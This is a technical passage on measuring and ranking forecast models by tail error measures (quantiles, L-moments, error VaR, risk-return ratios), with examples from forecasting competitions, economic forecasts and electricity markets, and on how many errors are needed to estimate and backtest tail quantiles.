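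### Sturdier measures of shape

Several alternatives avoid third and fourth powers. Quantile skewness compares the distances from the median to a high and a low quantile:

quantile skewness = (Q95 + Q5 − 2 × median) / (Q95 − Q5)

Quantile-based skewness lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when the upper quantile is farther from the median than the lower quantile is. Quantiles always exist, however heavy the tail.

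L-moments use the differences between sorted errors. Draw two errors at random and call the smaller x₁ and the larger x₂, then do the same with three errors and with four. Averaging over all possible draws gives

L₂ = average of (x₂ − x₁) / 2

L₃ = average of (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / 3

L₄ = average of (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / 4

L-skewness is L₃/L₂. It is positive if the largest of three errors tends to be farther from the middle one than the smallest is. L-kurtosis is L₄/L₂. It is high if the two outer errors in a group of four tend to be much farther apart than the two inner ones. Neither can exceed 1, and both exist whenever the mean does, so they are still defined for a tail index of 3 or even 1.5.

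The simplest alternative to kurtosis is a ratio of two absolute errors:

tail ratio = 99% error VaR / median absolute error

The 99% tail ratio is 3.8 for normal errors centred on zero. The next table applies all these measures to the twenty daily errors from the beginning, before and after a faulty meter turns the largest error from 26 into 260. It uses a 95% tail ratio because the 99% error VaR of twenty errors is the largest error.

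| Measure | Normal errors | Twenty errors | With the faulty reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 6.5 | 17.8 |
| Quantile skewness | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| L-skewness | 0 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Tail ratio, 95% | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The faulty reading raises skewness and kurtosis almost to the maximum possible with twenty errors. L-moments also change a great deal. The two quantile measures don't change at all, but they wouldn't have changed either if the error of 260 had been genuine. An analyst who has checked the largest errors can use L-moments, while quantile measures are safer for unchecked data.

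The tail ratio shares some weaknesses with the measures it combines or replaces. In the ramp example, halving the ordinary errors doubles the 99% ratio from 5.5 to 10.9, so the ratio should be reported with a measure of error size. For Model C, the ratio is only 1 because the failures lie beyond the 99% quantile. A histogram of the errors would show them as two small bars far from the rest. *Metrics for Evaluation of Solar Energy Forecasts* makes the distribution of forecast errors one of its six basic metrics, along with MAE and RMSE, which is sensible when there is room to print a chart.

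## Whether tail measures and averages rank models differently

The three invented models with the same MAE had very different tails. Real models might be more alike, because a method with large errors on average may simply have larger errors everywhere. For any model,

99% error VaR = MAE × (99% error VaR / MAE)

and the ratio in brackets depends only on the shape of the error distribution. If two models' errors have the same shape, the model with the lower MAE also has the lower error VaR and expected shortfall. A model with a 5% higher MAE can still have the lower error VaR, but only if its ratio is at least about 5% lower. The two rankings therefore diverge when models differ more in the shape of their errors than in the average size.

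### Eleven methods on two sets of series

Spiliotis and colleagues illustrate how tail measures and averages can rank models differently, using two unnamed methods that forecast 100 randomly chosen series from the M3 competition. Method A is slightly more accurate on average, with a mean error of 12.27% compared with 12.42% for Method B, but its largest error is 80.64%, compared with 46.28% for B. This single example doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

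Their main comparison is more informative. They ran their eleven methods on the 3,003 M3 series and on a random sample of 10,000 from ForeDeCk, a collection of more than 500,000 series for business forecasting. The table gives errors as percentages, with ranks in brackets. The 99% quantile again describes the hardest series, not the worst months.

| Method | M3, mean | M3, 99% quantile | ForeDeCk, mean | ForeDeCk, 99% quantile |
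|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.82 (1) | 66.01 (3) | 12.81 (1) | 71.79 (2) |
| Combination | 12.93 (2) | 67.89 (5) | 13.04 (3=) | 76.36 (4) |
| Bagged ETS | 12.95 (3) | 68.19 (6) | 13.04 (3=) | 80.98 (10) |
| MAPA | 13.05 (4) | 67.61 (4) | 13.01 (2) | 72.83 (3) |
| Damped smoothing | 13.06 (5) | 69.62 (7) | 13.23 (6) | 79.10 (9) |
| ETS | 13.07 (6) | 64.61 (2) | 13.17 (5) | 79.06 (8) |
| Simple smoothing | 13.44 (7) | 63.68 (1) | 13.64 (8) | 71.01 (1) |
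| ARIMA | 13.60 (8) | 76.26 (10) | 13.30 (7) | 78.58 (6) |
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 14.70 (9) | 73.78 (8) | 14.07 (9) | 77.84 (5) |
| Holt smoothing | 14.82 (10) | 90.05 (11) | 14.38 (10) | 96.80 (11) |
| Naive | 15.70 (11) | 75.45 (9) | 14.62 (11) | 78.96 (7) |

Simple exponential smoothing ranks seventh on one dataset and eighth on the other by mean error, but first on both by the 99% quantile. Apart from seasonal adjustments, it forecasts a flat line at a weighted average of recent values. Holt's version continues the recent trend in a straight line and has the worst 99% quantile on both datasets. Extending the trend probably explains the difference, because when a trend stops or reverses, a forecast that extends it gets further from the outcome with every step, while a flat forecast has a smaller error.

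A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between ranking models by the mean and by the 99% quantile of their errors is 0.60 on M3 and 0.34 on ForeDeCk. Spiliotis and colleagues also report the 95% quantile, for which the correlations with the mean are 0.96 and 0.87. So in these data the average is a good guide to how models rank on moderately bad series, but a weaker guide to how they rank on the worst ones.

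Some of that disagreement could be noise, since only about 30 of the M3 series lie beyond the 99% quantile. The ForeDeCk data allow a rough check. The methods' ForeDeCk ranks at the 99% quantile have a correlation of 0.60 with their M3 ranks at the same quantile, but only 0.33 with their M3 ranks by mean. This suggests that the tail ranking contains information that the average lacks, though with eleven methods the difference could easily be luck.

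The ranks also exaggerate the differences between the top models. Simple smoothing has a lower 99% quantile than Theta, by 4% on M3 and 1% on ForeDeCk, but its mean error is 5% and 6% higher, so most users would sensibly stay with Theta. The tail matters more in the choice between MAPA, which combines forecasts made at several time scales, and bagged ETS, which averages forecasts from many resampled versions of a series. On ForeDeCk their mean errors are 13.01% and 13.04%, but their 99% quantiles are 72.83% and 80.98%.

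The order changes so much among the better methods because their ratios of the 99% quantile to the mean vary more than their mean errors do. On M3, the eight methods with the lowest mean errors differ by only 6% in mean error, but their ratios range from 4.7 to 5.6, a difference of 18%. On ForeDeCk, the differences are 6% and 19%.

Large errors also affect averages. After a transformation that reduces the influence of extreme values, ETS is slightly more accurate than Theta on both datasets. Without the transformation, Theta has the lower mean error because its errors vary less from series to series. Spiliotis and colleagues conclude that avoiding large errors may improve average accuracy more than being better on most series.

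### The Risk Measure

Spiliotis and colleagues nevertheless object to ranking methods by quantiles. Somebody has to pick the quantile arbitrarily, and different choices produce different winners. On M3, Theta is best at 75% and 95%, MAPA at 90% and simple smoothing at 99%. They also object that a high quantile considers only bad cases and ignores how accurate a method usually is. They propose a single number, the Risk Measure, which they calculate in four steps:

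1. Take each series' error, u, and transform it with the Box–Cox formula, (u^λ − 1) / λ, or ln u if λ is zero. Choose the λ that makes the transformed errors look most like a normal distribution.
2. Test whether the transformed errors are close enough to normal.
3. Add the mean of the transformed errors, m, to their standard deviation, s.
4. Reverse the transformation to get back to a percentage.

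The last two steps amount to

Risk Measure = [λ(m + s) + 1]^(1/λ)

For Theta on M3, λ is 0.10, m is 2.29 and s is 1.36. Adding m and s gives 3.65, and (1 + 0.10 × 3.65)^10 is about 22.5%. The transformation suits these data well because the errors are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms are roughly normal. All eleven methods passed the normality test on both datasets.

But the Risk Measure is itself a quantile. In a normal distribution, 84% of values lie below the mean plus one standard deviation. Reversing the transformation doesn't change the order of the errors, so about 84% of the original errors lie below the Risk Measure. In the published figures, every method's Risk Measure does lie between its 75% and 90% quantiles. Adding one standard deviation is therefore as arbitrary as choosing the 84% quantile. With 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 99% quantile, simple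 smoothing would rise from seventh place on one dataset and eighth on the other to second on both.

An 84% quantile is also too low to reveal rare failures. For the two methods from the first example, the Risk Measure is 21.76 for A and 21.63 for B. It favours B, as intended, but only by 0.6%, even though A's largest error is 74% larger than B's. On M3, the Risk Measure ranks all eleven methods in the same order as the mean, so it adds little to the ranking by mean, although Spiliotis and colleagues treat the stable ranking across datasets as a strength.

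A separate problem affects all their results. They measure errors with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = (2/k) × Σ |y − f| / (|y| + |f|) × 100%

where y is the outcome, f is the forecast and k is the number of steps forecast. It can't exceed 200%. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 300 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 3,000 has one of 187%, although the second forecast is wrong by 14.5 times as much. The formula also treats the two directions differently, since a forecast of 50 scores 67% and a forecast of 150 only 40%. The cap keeps near-zero outcomes from producing absurd percentages, but it also compresses the largest over-forecasts, so the methods' tails may differ more than the table suggests.

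### Forecast gains as investment returns

Investors don't judge a fund by its average return alone, and Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, applies their methods to forecasts. The "return" in each period, r, is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, so it is positive when the model beats the benchmark. With r̄ as the average return, s as its standard deviation and T as the number of periods, the main measures are:

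| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | r̄ / s | average gain with all variation in the gains |
| Sortino ratio | r̄ / √(Σ min(r, 0)² / T) | average gain with the periods of underperformance |
| Omega ratio | Σ max(r, 0) / Σ max(−r, 0) | total gains with total losses |
| Maximum drawdown | largest fall of the cumulative return from an earlier peak | the worst stretch, whether one period or many |

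In an invented example, one model gains 1 in eight of ten quarters and loses 1.5 in the other two. A second model gains 1 in nine quarters and loses 4 in one. Both have an average gain of 0.5, but the first has a higher Sharpe ratio (0.47 against 0.32), Sortino ratio (0.75 against 0.40) and Omega ratio (2.67 against 2.25). The second model's maximum drawdown is 4. The first model's is 3 if its two bad quarters are consecutive, but only 1.5 if they are far apart. Drawdown is the only one of these four measures that depends on the order of the quarters.

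If gains are uncorrelated over time, multiplying the Sharpe ratio by √T gives the Diebold–Mariano test statistic. Someone who prefers models with a more statistically significant advantage is therefore already adjusting for risk, although the test treats unusually large gains and unusually large losses alike.

These ratios all measure the risk of switching from the benchmark to the model, not the tail of the model's own errors. If the model and the benchmark both miss a recession by the same amount, the return is zero and the quarter counts as harmless. Switching risk matters to an institution that has to justify its choice of model, but a grid operator would care about the size of the error, whatever the benchmark did.

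### Professional forecasters against machine learning

Goulet Coulombe used the ratios to compare machine learning with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which takes the median prediction of dozens of economists. Both forecast US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and housing starts. The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts each series from its own last four values. The table shows selected results, based on squared errors. The second column is the reduction in mean squared error compared with the benchmark.

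| Target and model | Reduction | Sortino | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP, one quarter ahead, 2007–2019** | | | |
| Professionals | 19% | 1.80 | 3.78 |
| Neural network | 21% | 1.09 | 2.22 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 29% | 2.85 | 4.03 |
| **GDP, four quarters ahead, 2007–2019** | | | |
| Professionals | 14% | 1.97 | 3.65 |
| TabPFN | 16% | 1.28 | 2.51 |
| **Unemployment, one quarter ahead, 2007–2019** | | | |
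| Professionals | −14% | −0.20 | 0.66 |
| LGB+ | 55% | 7.73 | 11.48 |
| **Unemployment, four quarters ahead, 2007–2019** | | | |
| Random forest | 20% | 4.82 | 8.46 |
| Neural network | 18% | 0.51 | 1.79 |
| **Inflation, one quarter ahead, 2007–2019** | | | |
| Professionals | 25% | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Hemisphere neural network | 22% | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| **Inflation, one quarter ahead, 2021–2025** | | | |
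| Professionals | −154% | −0.84 | 0.21 |
| Hemisphere neural network | 7% | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 12% | 0.58 | 1.59 |

Kernel ridge regression fits curved relationships, and a random forest averages many decision trees. LGB+ combines decision trees with linear corrections. TabPFN is a large model trained in advance on artificial tables. The hemisphere network has separate parts for influences such as inflation expectations and commodity prices.

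Goulet Coulombe concludes that the professionals are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, not because they are the most accurate. The GDP forecasts four quarters ahead support this, since TabPFN reduced the squared error slightly more but the professionals had better Sortino and Omega ratios. The clearest case of similar averages with different risks is in the unemployment forecasts a year ahead, where the random forest and the neural network made similar average gains but the forest's Sortino ratio was more than nine times as high.

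Other results contradict the conclusion. Kernel ridge regression beat the professionals on GDP one quarter ahead, both on average and by the Sortino and Omega ratios. LGB+ was far better than the professionals on unemployment, where they did worse than the benchmark. The professionals avoided severe failures in some periods, but after 2021, when inflation surged and a reliable inflation forecast was most valuable, they had the largest average squared error of all eleven forecasts compared with the benchmark.

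Sortino ratios, like Sharpe ratios, become misleading when a model does worse than its benchmark. For inflation after 2021, the professionals had an average return of −1.54 and a Sortino ratio of −0.84. LightGBM, a widely used tree-based method, had an average return of −1.48 and a ratio of −0.94. The professionals lost more on average and had larger downside variation, yet their ratio looks better because dividing a negative return by a larger downside variation brings the ratio closer to zero.

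The published drawdowns also need careful reading. For GDP one quarter ahead, the professionals' maximum drawdown is listed as 0.13, but their average return and the two ratios imply that they lost at least 0.16 in a single quarter. A maximum drawdown can't be smaller than the loss in any one quarter, so the listed figure must be on another scale, perhaps as a share of the earlier peak.

Even here, adjusting for risk changed the rankings less than the individual examples suggest. The rank correlation between average return and Sortino ratio across the ten models is 0.89 for GDP one quarter ahead and 0.83 for unemployment four quarters ahead. Some agreement is expected because the average return is the numerator of the Sortino ratio. The samples are also small, with 51 quarters before the pandemic and at most 17 after it. One bad quarter can change a Sortino ratio considerably, so Goulet Coulombe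 describes the later results as suggestive.

### The M4 competition

Goulet Coulombe found much closer agreement in the M4 competition's 48,000 monthly series. Here a return is the percentage by which a method improves on a seasonally adjusted naive forecast for one series, so the ratios measure reliability across series instead of over time. One version of the analysis used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's MAE by that of a simple forecast on past data. The fifteen methods in the published table rank in the same order by average improvement, Sharpe ratio, Sortino ratio and Omega ratio, apart from ties.

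Goulet Coulombe's explanation is that a method that does well on many different series is unlikely to fail catastrophically on any of them. Another, simpler reason may be that the methods had similar spreads. The average improvement ranges from 4.8% to 11.6%, but its standard deviation ranges only from 71% to 78%, and dividing by nearly equal numbers can't change the order much. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with methods that fail in different ways, as simple smoothing and Holt's method do.

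M4 also used the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines MASE with sMAPE. Switching from MASE to OWA changed the ranking of methods more than adjusting for risk did. The rank correlation between average improvement under MASE and average improvement under OWA is 0.78, and a different method comes first under each. Under OWA, the rank correlation between average improvement and Sortino ratio is 0.93.

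Other research on averages gives mixed results. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical study, found only small discrepancies between error measures, especially within the same category, such as percentage or scaled errors. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) found rank similarities on retail sales ranging from 0.94, between MASE and its squared counterpart, to 0.26, between MAE and a price-weighted version. According to the paper, such figures are less reliable for unstable measures. Weighting products by price can therefore reorder methods more than squaring the errors does. By comparison, a correlation of 0.60 between a mean and a 99% quantile is not unusually low.

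### Electricity prices and battery profits

A different ranking is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) tested this by measuring profits. They produced 192 forecasts of German day-ahead electricity prices, using two kinds of linear model and a small neural network with different settings and amounts of past data. For every day from 2020 to 2024, each forecast determined when a simulated battery bought and sold electricity.

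They simulated two batteries that each store 3 megawatt-hours and complete one cycle a day. One charges fully in one hour and the other in three. Profit is the income from selling electricity minus the cost of buying it, energy losses and operating costs. In 2024, the faster battery earned an average of €102.57 a day per megawatt-hour with the best forecast and €83.38 with the worst. It would have earned €109.05 with perfect price forecasts.

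The abstract mentions seven statistical measures, but the results cover six. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with profit across all 192 forecasts, averaged over one-year windows. Lower values are better for every measure except the daily correlation, so the others should have rank correlations close to −1 if they are useful.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
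| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Spread of the errors within a day | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Daily correlation of forecast and actual prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Hours by which the forecast missed the daily high and low | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Price difference caused by missing the high and low | −0.96 | −0.90 |

RMSE and MAE were poor guides because scheduling the battery doesn't depend on the price level. If a forecast is €30 too high in every hour, its MAE is €30, but it still identifies the cheapest and most expensive hours correctly. In an illustration by Maciejowska and colleagues, two forecasts both have an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9, but one earns €24.68 and the other €0.16. The more profitable forecast follows the shape of the day's prices much more closely.

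In slides on the same study, Lipiecki, Maciejowska and Uniejewski (2025) add that the neural networks were the most accurate type of model but at their best earned almost no more than the others. For the two linear types, estimating one set of parameters for all hours gave a higher RMSE and MAE than estimating each hour separately, but it brought the highest profits.

The measure that tracked profit best is almost a direct measure of profit. It adds how far the price in the chosen selling hour was below the daily high to how far the price in the chosen buying hour was above the daily low. For the one-hour battery, this sum is almost exactly the income lost to a bad forecast, apart from energy losses. Maciejowska and colleagues acknowledge the close connection. The correlation of −0.96 is therefore weak evidence about statistical measures in general, but it supports the argument for averaging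 a loss that fits the decision.

This study didn't test any tail measures, so it isn't evidence for them. They would probably have had the same weakness as MAE. For the forecast that is €30 too high in every hour, the 99% error VaR, expected shortfall and maximum error are also €30. All of these measures summarize the sizes of individual errors, while the battery's profit depends on how errors in different hours relate to each other.

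Even a measure designed for the decision can stop tracking profit. For the one-hour battery, the absolute correlation between profit and the number of hours missed fell from about 0.75 to 0.1 within a year near the end of the test. More solar power had created a second low-price period at midday, so a forecast that pointed to midday instead of night could be wrong by many hours but hardly reduce profit. The correlation between profit and the price-based measure stayed above 0.90 for that battery throughout.

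### Where the rankings diverge

A tail measure is most likely to change the choice between models whose averages are nearly equal, as with MAPA and bagged ETS. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) likewise found that models of California's electricity demand with similar average errors can need materially different reserves. A model with a much worse average needs an unusually thin tail to rank better on a tail measure. The quantile also has to be high enough for the rankings to differ much. In the comparison of eleven methods, the 95% quantile mostly gave the same ranking as the mean.

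Differences between the two rankings also depend on whether the models fail for different reasons. A flat forecast and a trend forecast react differently when a trend breaks, and so do an economist and a neural network when inflation surges. If the test period contains no such event, neither the average nor the tail measure will show the difference.

*TS-Fault* created such events by corrupting the data given to 21 forecasting models. The models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and robustness. Three large pretrained models were among the most accurate on clean data, but corruption increased their errors more than any other model's, both in absolute terms and relative to their clean errors. A ranking can therefore depend more on which conditions the test includes than on which statistic summarises the errors. Because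 the faults were artificial, however, the result doesn't show how often rankings would reverse in practice.

### A comparison that could settle the question

None of these studies compared MAE, RMSE, error VaR, expected shortfall and maximum error on the same large set of individual forecast errors. The M4 forecasts would be a good place to start because 480 of the 48,000 monthly series lie beyond the 99% quantile, compared with about 30 in M3. An analyst could calculate the quantiles without dividing by an average gain, and use scaled errors with no upper limit.

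A second part of the comparison would need long hourly or daily records, because the M4 series can show which methods fail on difficult series but not how often a method fails on one series over time. It should include very different methods and cover enough years to include storms, price shocks and other disruptions. Pretrained models should be tested on outcomes from after their training, because recent benchmarks can no longer reliably rule out that such models were trained on the test data, as Zhao and colleagues note.

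An analyst could settle the question by splitting each record by date, ranking the models by every measure on the earlier part, and checking which ranking best predicts the large errors and actual costs in the later part. If ranking by the earlier 99% error VaR predicts the later tail better than ranking by MAE, users who fear large errors should choose models by a tail measure. If MAE predicts the later tail equally well, they can choose by MAE and use the error VaR only to decide how much reserve to hold.

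## Whether a tail quantile can be estimated from the errors available

Ranking models by 99% error VaR only makes sense if the record contains enough large errors to estimate it. On average, n(1 − α) of n errors fall beyond the α quantile, so 500 errors include an average of five beyond the 99% quantile, and 1,000 include ten. In samples of 500 independent errors, the number beyond the true 99% quantile has a standard deviation of 2.2, so one record could easily contain three such errors and another seven.

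### The standard error of a quantile

For a large sample of independent errors, the standard error of a sample quantile is approximately

√(α(1 − α)/n) / f(q)

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the height of the density curve at that point. The square root is the standard deviation of the share of errors at or below q. Dividing by the density turns that share into megawatts. Far out in the tail the density is low and the errors lie far apart, so a small deviation in the share moves the quantile a long way.

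The standard error of a mean is s/√n, which doesn't depend on the density at any one point. The table shows the standard errors of the mean and the tail quantile of absolute errors, each as a percentage of the true value. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has a tail index of 3.

| | Normal, 1,000 errors | Heavy tail, 1,000 errors | Normal, 10,000 errors | Heavy tail, 10,000 errors |
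|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.4% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Error VaR, 95% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Error VaR, 99% | 4.2% | 11.2% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Error VaR, 99.9% | – | – | 2.7% | 10.7% |

Two cells in the last row are empty because only about one of 1,000 errors falls beyond the 99.9% quantile, which is too few for the formula to hold. An analyst needs about three times as many errors to estimate the 99% error VaR as precisely as the MAE if the errors are normal, and almost nine times as many in the heavy-tailed case.

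Mean squared error is harder to estimate than the MAE when errors are heavy-tailed. With a tail index of 3, the 99% quantile has a finite standard error but the mean squared error does not.

For a power-law tail with index κ, the formula simplifies. The standard error is roughly 1/(κ√k) as a fraction of the quantile, where k is the expected number of errors beyond the quantile. With κ = 3, the standard error is about 11% when k is 10 and 5% when k is 44. At the 99.9% level, a k of 44 requires 44,000 independent errors, or five years of hourly forecasts.

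### An interval from the sorted errors

The density in the tail is about as hard to estimate as the quantile itself. Fortunately, there is a confidence interval that doesn't need it. Each independent error has a probability α of lying at or below the true quantile, whatever the shape of a continuous distribution, so the number of errors there follows a binomial distribution. The quantile lies between the i-th and j-th smallest errors if at least i errors, but fewer than j, are at or below it:

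P(x₍ᵢ₎ ≤ q ≤ x₍ⱼ₎) = Σ C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from i to j − 1

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n.

With 1,000 errors and a level of 99%, an average of ten errors lie above the true quantile. The probability of four or fewer is 2.9%, and the probability of 18 or more is 1.4%. In the remaining 95.7% of cases, between five and 17 errors lie above the quantile, so it falls between the 18th-largest and the fifth-largest error. These errors, the 983rd and 996th in ascending order, therefore form a 95.7% confidence interval.

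The interval's width in megawatts depends on the tail. For normal errors, the interval typically runs from 8% below the true value to 10% above it. For the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, it runs from 18% below to 32% above. The interval usually extends farther above the true value than below it because the largest errors are also the farthest apart.

Farkas, Fringuellotti and Tunaru, in *Regulatory Capital Requirements*, applied this method to losses on the S&P 500 and the dollar–pound exchange rate. They found that the intervals begin to stabilise at about 520 days, or two years of data, which they treat as the minimum. This minimum seems too low for the 99% level. With 520 losses, the 95% confidence interval that spans the fewest ranks runs from the tenth-largest loss to the largest, so a single extreme day sets the upper limit.

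### The smallest sample that gives an upper limit

If all n errors lie below the true quantile, the record contains no upper limit for it. With independent errors this happens with probability αⁿ. For the maximum to exceed the quantile with 95% confidence, αⁿ must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln α

| Quantile | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

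As a rule of thumb, estimating the α-quantile requires a sample of about n = 3/(1 − α) errors. South-east and south-west Europe size their reserves at the 99.99% quantile, which requires about 30,000. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so a year's record would be just long enough if the imbalances were independent.

This minimum gives a safe upper limit but not an accurate one. With 299 errors and a tail index of 3, the largest error is more than 1.6 times the true 99% quantile in half of all samples and more than three times it in a tenth. More errors allow a tighter limit. From 473 errors onwards, the second-largest error can serve as the limit. With 1,000 errors, the fifth-largest can, and it is typically about 1.3 times the true quantile.

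### Smoothing and resampling

A sample quantile normally uses only one or two of the sorted errors, which seems wasteful. The Harrell–Davis estimator instead takes a weighted average of all the errors. The weight of the i-th smallest error is the probability that a beta-distributed variable, with parameters (n + 1)α and (n + 1)(1 − α), falls between (i − 1)/n and i/n. For the 99% quantile of 500 errors, the ten largest get 97% of the weight.

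When the data are normal, this average is more precise than an average of two sorted values, according to *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions* (2023). But no estimator is always best, according to *Global comparisons of medians and other quantiles in a one-way design* (2015). For the median, the smoothed estimate has a larger standard error than the ordinary one when the tails are heavy enough. Smoothing also helps little when one error gets most of the weight. With 100 errors and a level of 99%, the largest error gets about 63% of it.

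The bootstrap draws n errors at random, with replacement, from a record of n errors, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. It works reasonably well for quantiles with plenty of errors beyond them, but it fails for the maximum. A resample misses the largest error with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 37% for large n, so about 63% of resamples have the same maximum as the record and none has a larger one. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof that the problem doesn't go away as the sample grows.

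Estimates of very high quantiles fail in the same way. With 500 independent errors, there is a 61% chance that all of them lie below the true 99.9% quantile. A bootstrap interval can't extend past the largest observed error, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the true value at least 61% of the time.

One remedy is to draw fewer errors than the record contains, a method called the m-out-of-n bootstrap. If the analyst draws 100 errors from 1,000, the largest appears in only about 10% of resamples. *moonboot* (2024), a software package for this method, uses the maximum as one of its test cases. The analyst still has to convert the results for samples of 100 into an answer for 1,000, and the conversion depends on how heavy the tail is. For quantile levels beyond the data, the analyst can instead fit a model of the tail.

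### When large errors come together

The standard error formula assumes independent errors, but hourly errors are rarely independent. If a demand model misses a cold front at noon, it will probably still be wrong at one o'clock. A year of hourly forecasts has about 88 errors beyond the 99% quantile. If they come in eleven spells of eight hours each, the record contains only eleven independent events, and the standard error of the quantile is √8, or about 2.8, times what the formula gives. With a tail index of 3, it rises from 3.6% to about 10%. Counting the separate spells is a quick way to check whether the number of hours overstates the evidence.

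Clustering reduces the reliability of the estimate most at the highest quantile levels. For the European regions that use 99.99%, a year's largest imbalance would have a 97% chance of exceeding the true quantile if quarter-hours were independent. If the extreme quarter-hours come in four-hour spells instead, a year contains on average only 0.2 such spells, and the chance falls to 20%. The calculated reserve would then probably be too low, even though it is based on more than 35,000 observations.

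Block resampling gives a more realistic interval. The analyst cuts the record of errors into blocks long enough to contain a whole bad spell, such as weeks, and draws blocks with replacement until the new record is as long as the original. The analyst then recalculates the quantile, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When one event affects many series, such as a snowstorm that hits every shop in a chain, each block should include all the shops, because resampling them separately would split up large errors that occurred on the same day.

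Resampling a year of errors by week leaves only 52 weeks to draw from, and no resample can contain a week worse than the worst on record. *The Functional Average Treatment Effect* (2023) notes that block methods typically assume there is no dependence over very long periods, so they would suit a model that fails for two days at a time better than one that is wrong for a whole winter.

### Comparing two models on the same days

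When two models are tested on the same days, the same storms affect both models' errors, and a comparison should make use of that. Suppose that over 1,000 days model A's error exceeds 900 megawatts on 12 days and model B's on 20, including nine days when both do. If the counts came from separate tests, the difference of 8 would have a standard error of √(12 + 20), or 5.7, and could easily be due to chance.

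But the nine days when both models failed don't show which is better. A alone failed on three of the other 14 days and B alone on eleven. If the models were equally good, each of those 14 days would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 5.7%, compared with about 16% for the unmatched comparison. The matched comparison gives much stronger evidence from the same data, though it isn't conclusive.

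An analyst can compare two models' tail quantiles by resampling days or weeks, keeping both models' errors for each period together. Each resample gives a 99% error VaR for each model and the difference between the two. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the models' quantiles probably differ.

Another approach is to add each model's one-sided error VaR to its demand forecast, which gives an upper limit that demand should rarely exceed. The pinball loss can score that limit on later days, and the Diebold–Mariano test then shows whether one model's average loss is significantly lower. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, tested how well this works for financial VaR by simulating heavy-tailed daily returns and comparing the true VaR with one that wrongly assumed a normal distribution. On a $1 million portfolio, the true 99% VaR would be $26,147 and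 the normal one $22,995. The table shows how often the test found a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Days | 99% VaR, right model favoured | 99% VaR, wrong model favoured | 90% VaR, right model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 18% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.4% | 42% |
| 2,500 | 15.2% | 0.3% | 77% |

With a year of data at the 99% level, a significant result was about four times as likely to favour the wrong model as the right one. The two models' forecasts differ by $3,152, and the wrong model gives the lower one. On an ordinary day, the higher forecast's pinball loss is greater by 1% of that difference, or $32. On a day when the actual loss exceeds both forecasts, the lower forecast's pinball loss is greater by 99% of the difference, or $3,120. The wrong model can win because a year has only two or three such days on average, and it scores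 better if none occur.

Bauer's results were worse when volatility changed over time, as it does in real markets. The test then favoured the wrong model in 10% of one-year samples, and even with ten years of data it identified the right one only 9% of the time. Forecasters whose errors are larger in winter than in summer can expect similar difficulties.

### Checking the quantile on later data

An analyst who has estimated a 99% quantile from past errors can check it by counting how often later errors exceed it. Banks test their VaR models this way. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016) note in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* that the regulatory tests still rely mainly on exceedances of the 99% VaR, although the capital rules have moved to expected shortfall.

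Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether the count is compatible with the intended rate. If T₁ of T errors exceed the quantile, T₀ = T − T₁ do not, and p is the intended rate, it computes

LR = −2 ln { [(1 − p)^T₀ × p^T₁] / [(1 − π)^T₀ × π^T₁] }, with π = T₁ / T

as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out. The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence at the intended rate, and the denominator is its probability at the rate that actually occurred. If the model is correct, the result exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in a large sample.

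For 250 days and a rate of 1%, the test rejects a model with no exceedances or with seven or more. A correct model has none in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test rejects it 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the true rate is 2%, twice the intended one, the test rejects the model in only 24% of years. With 1,000 days, the test accepts five to 16 exceedances and rejects a model whose true rate is 2% in 78% of cases.

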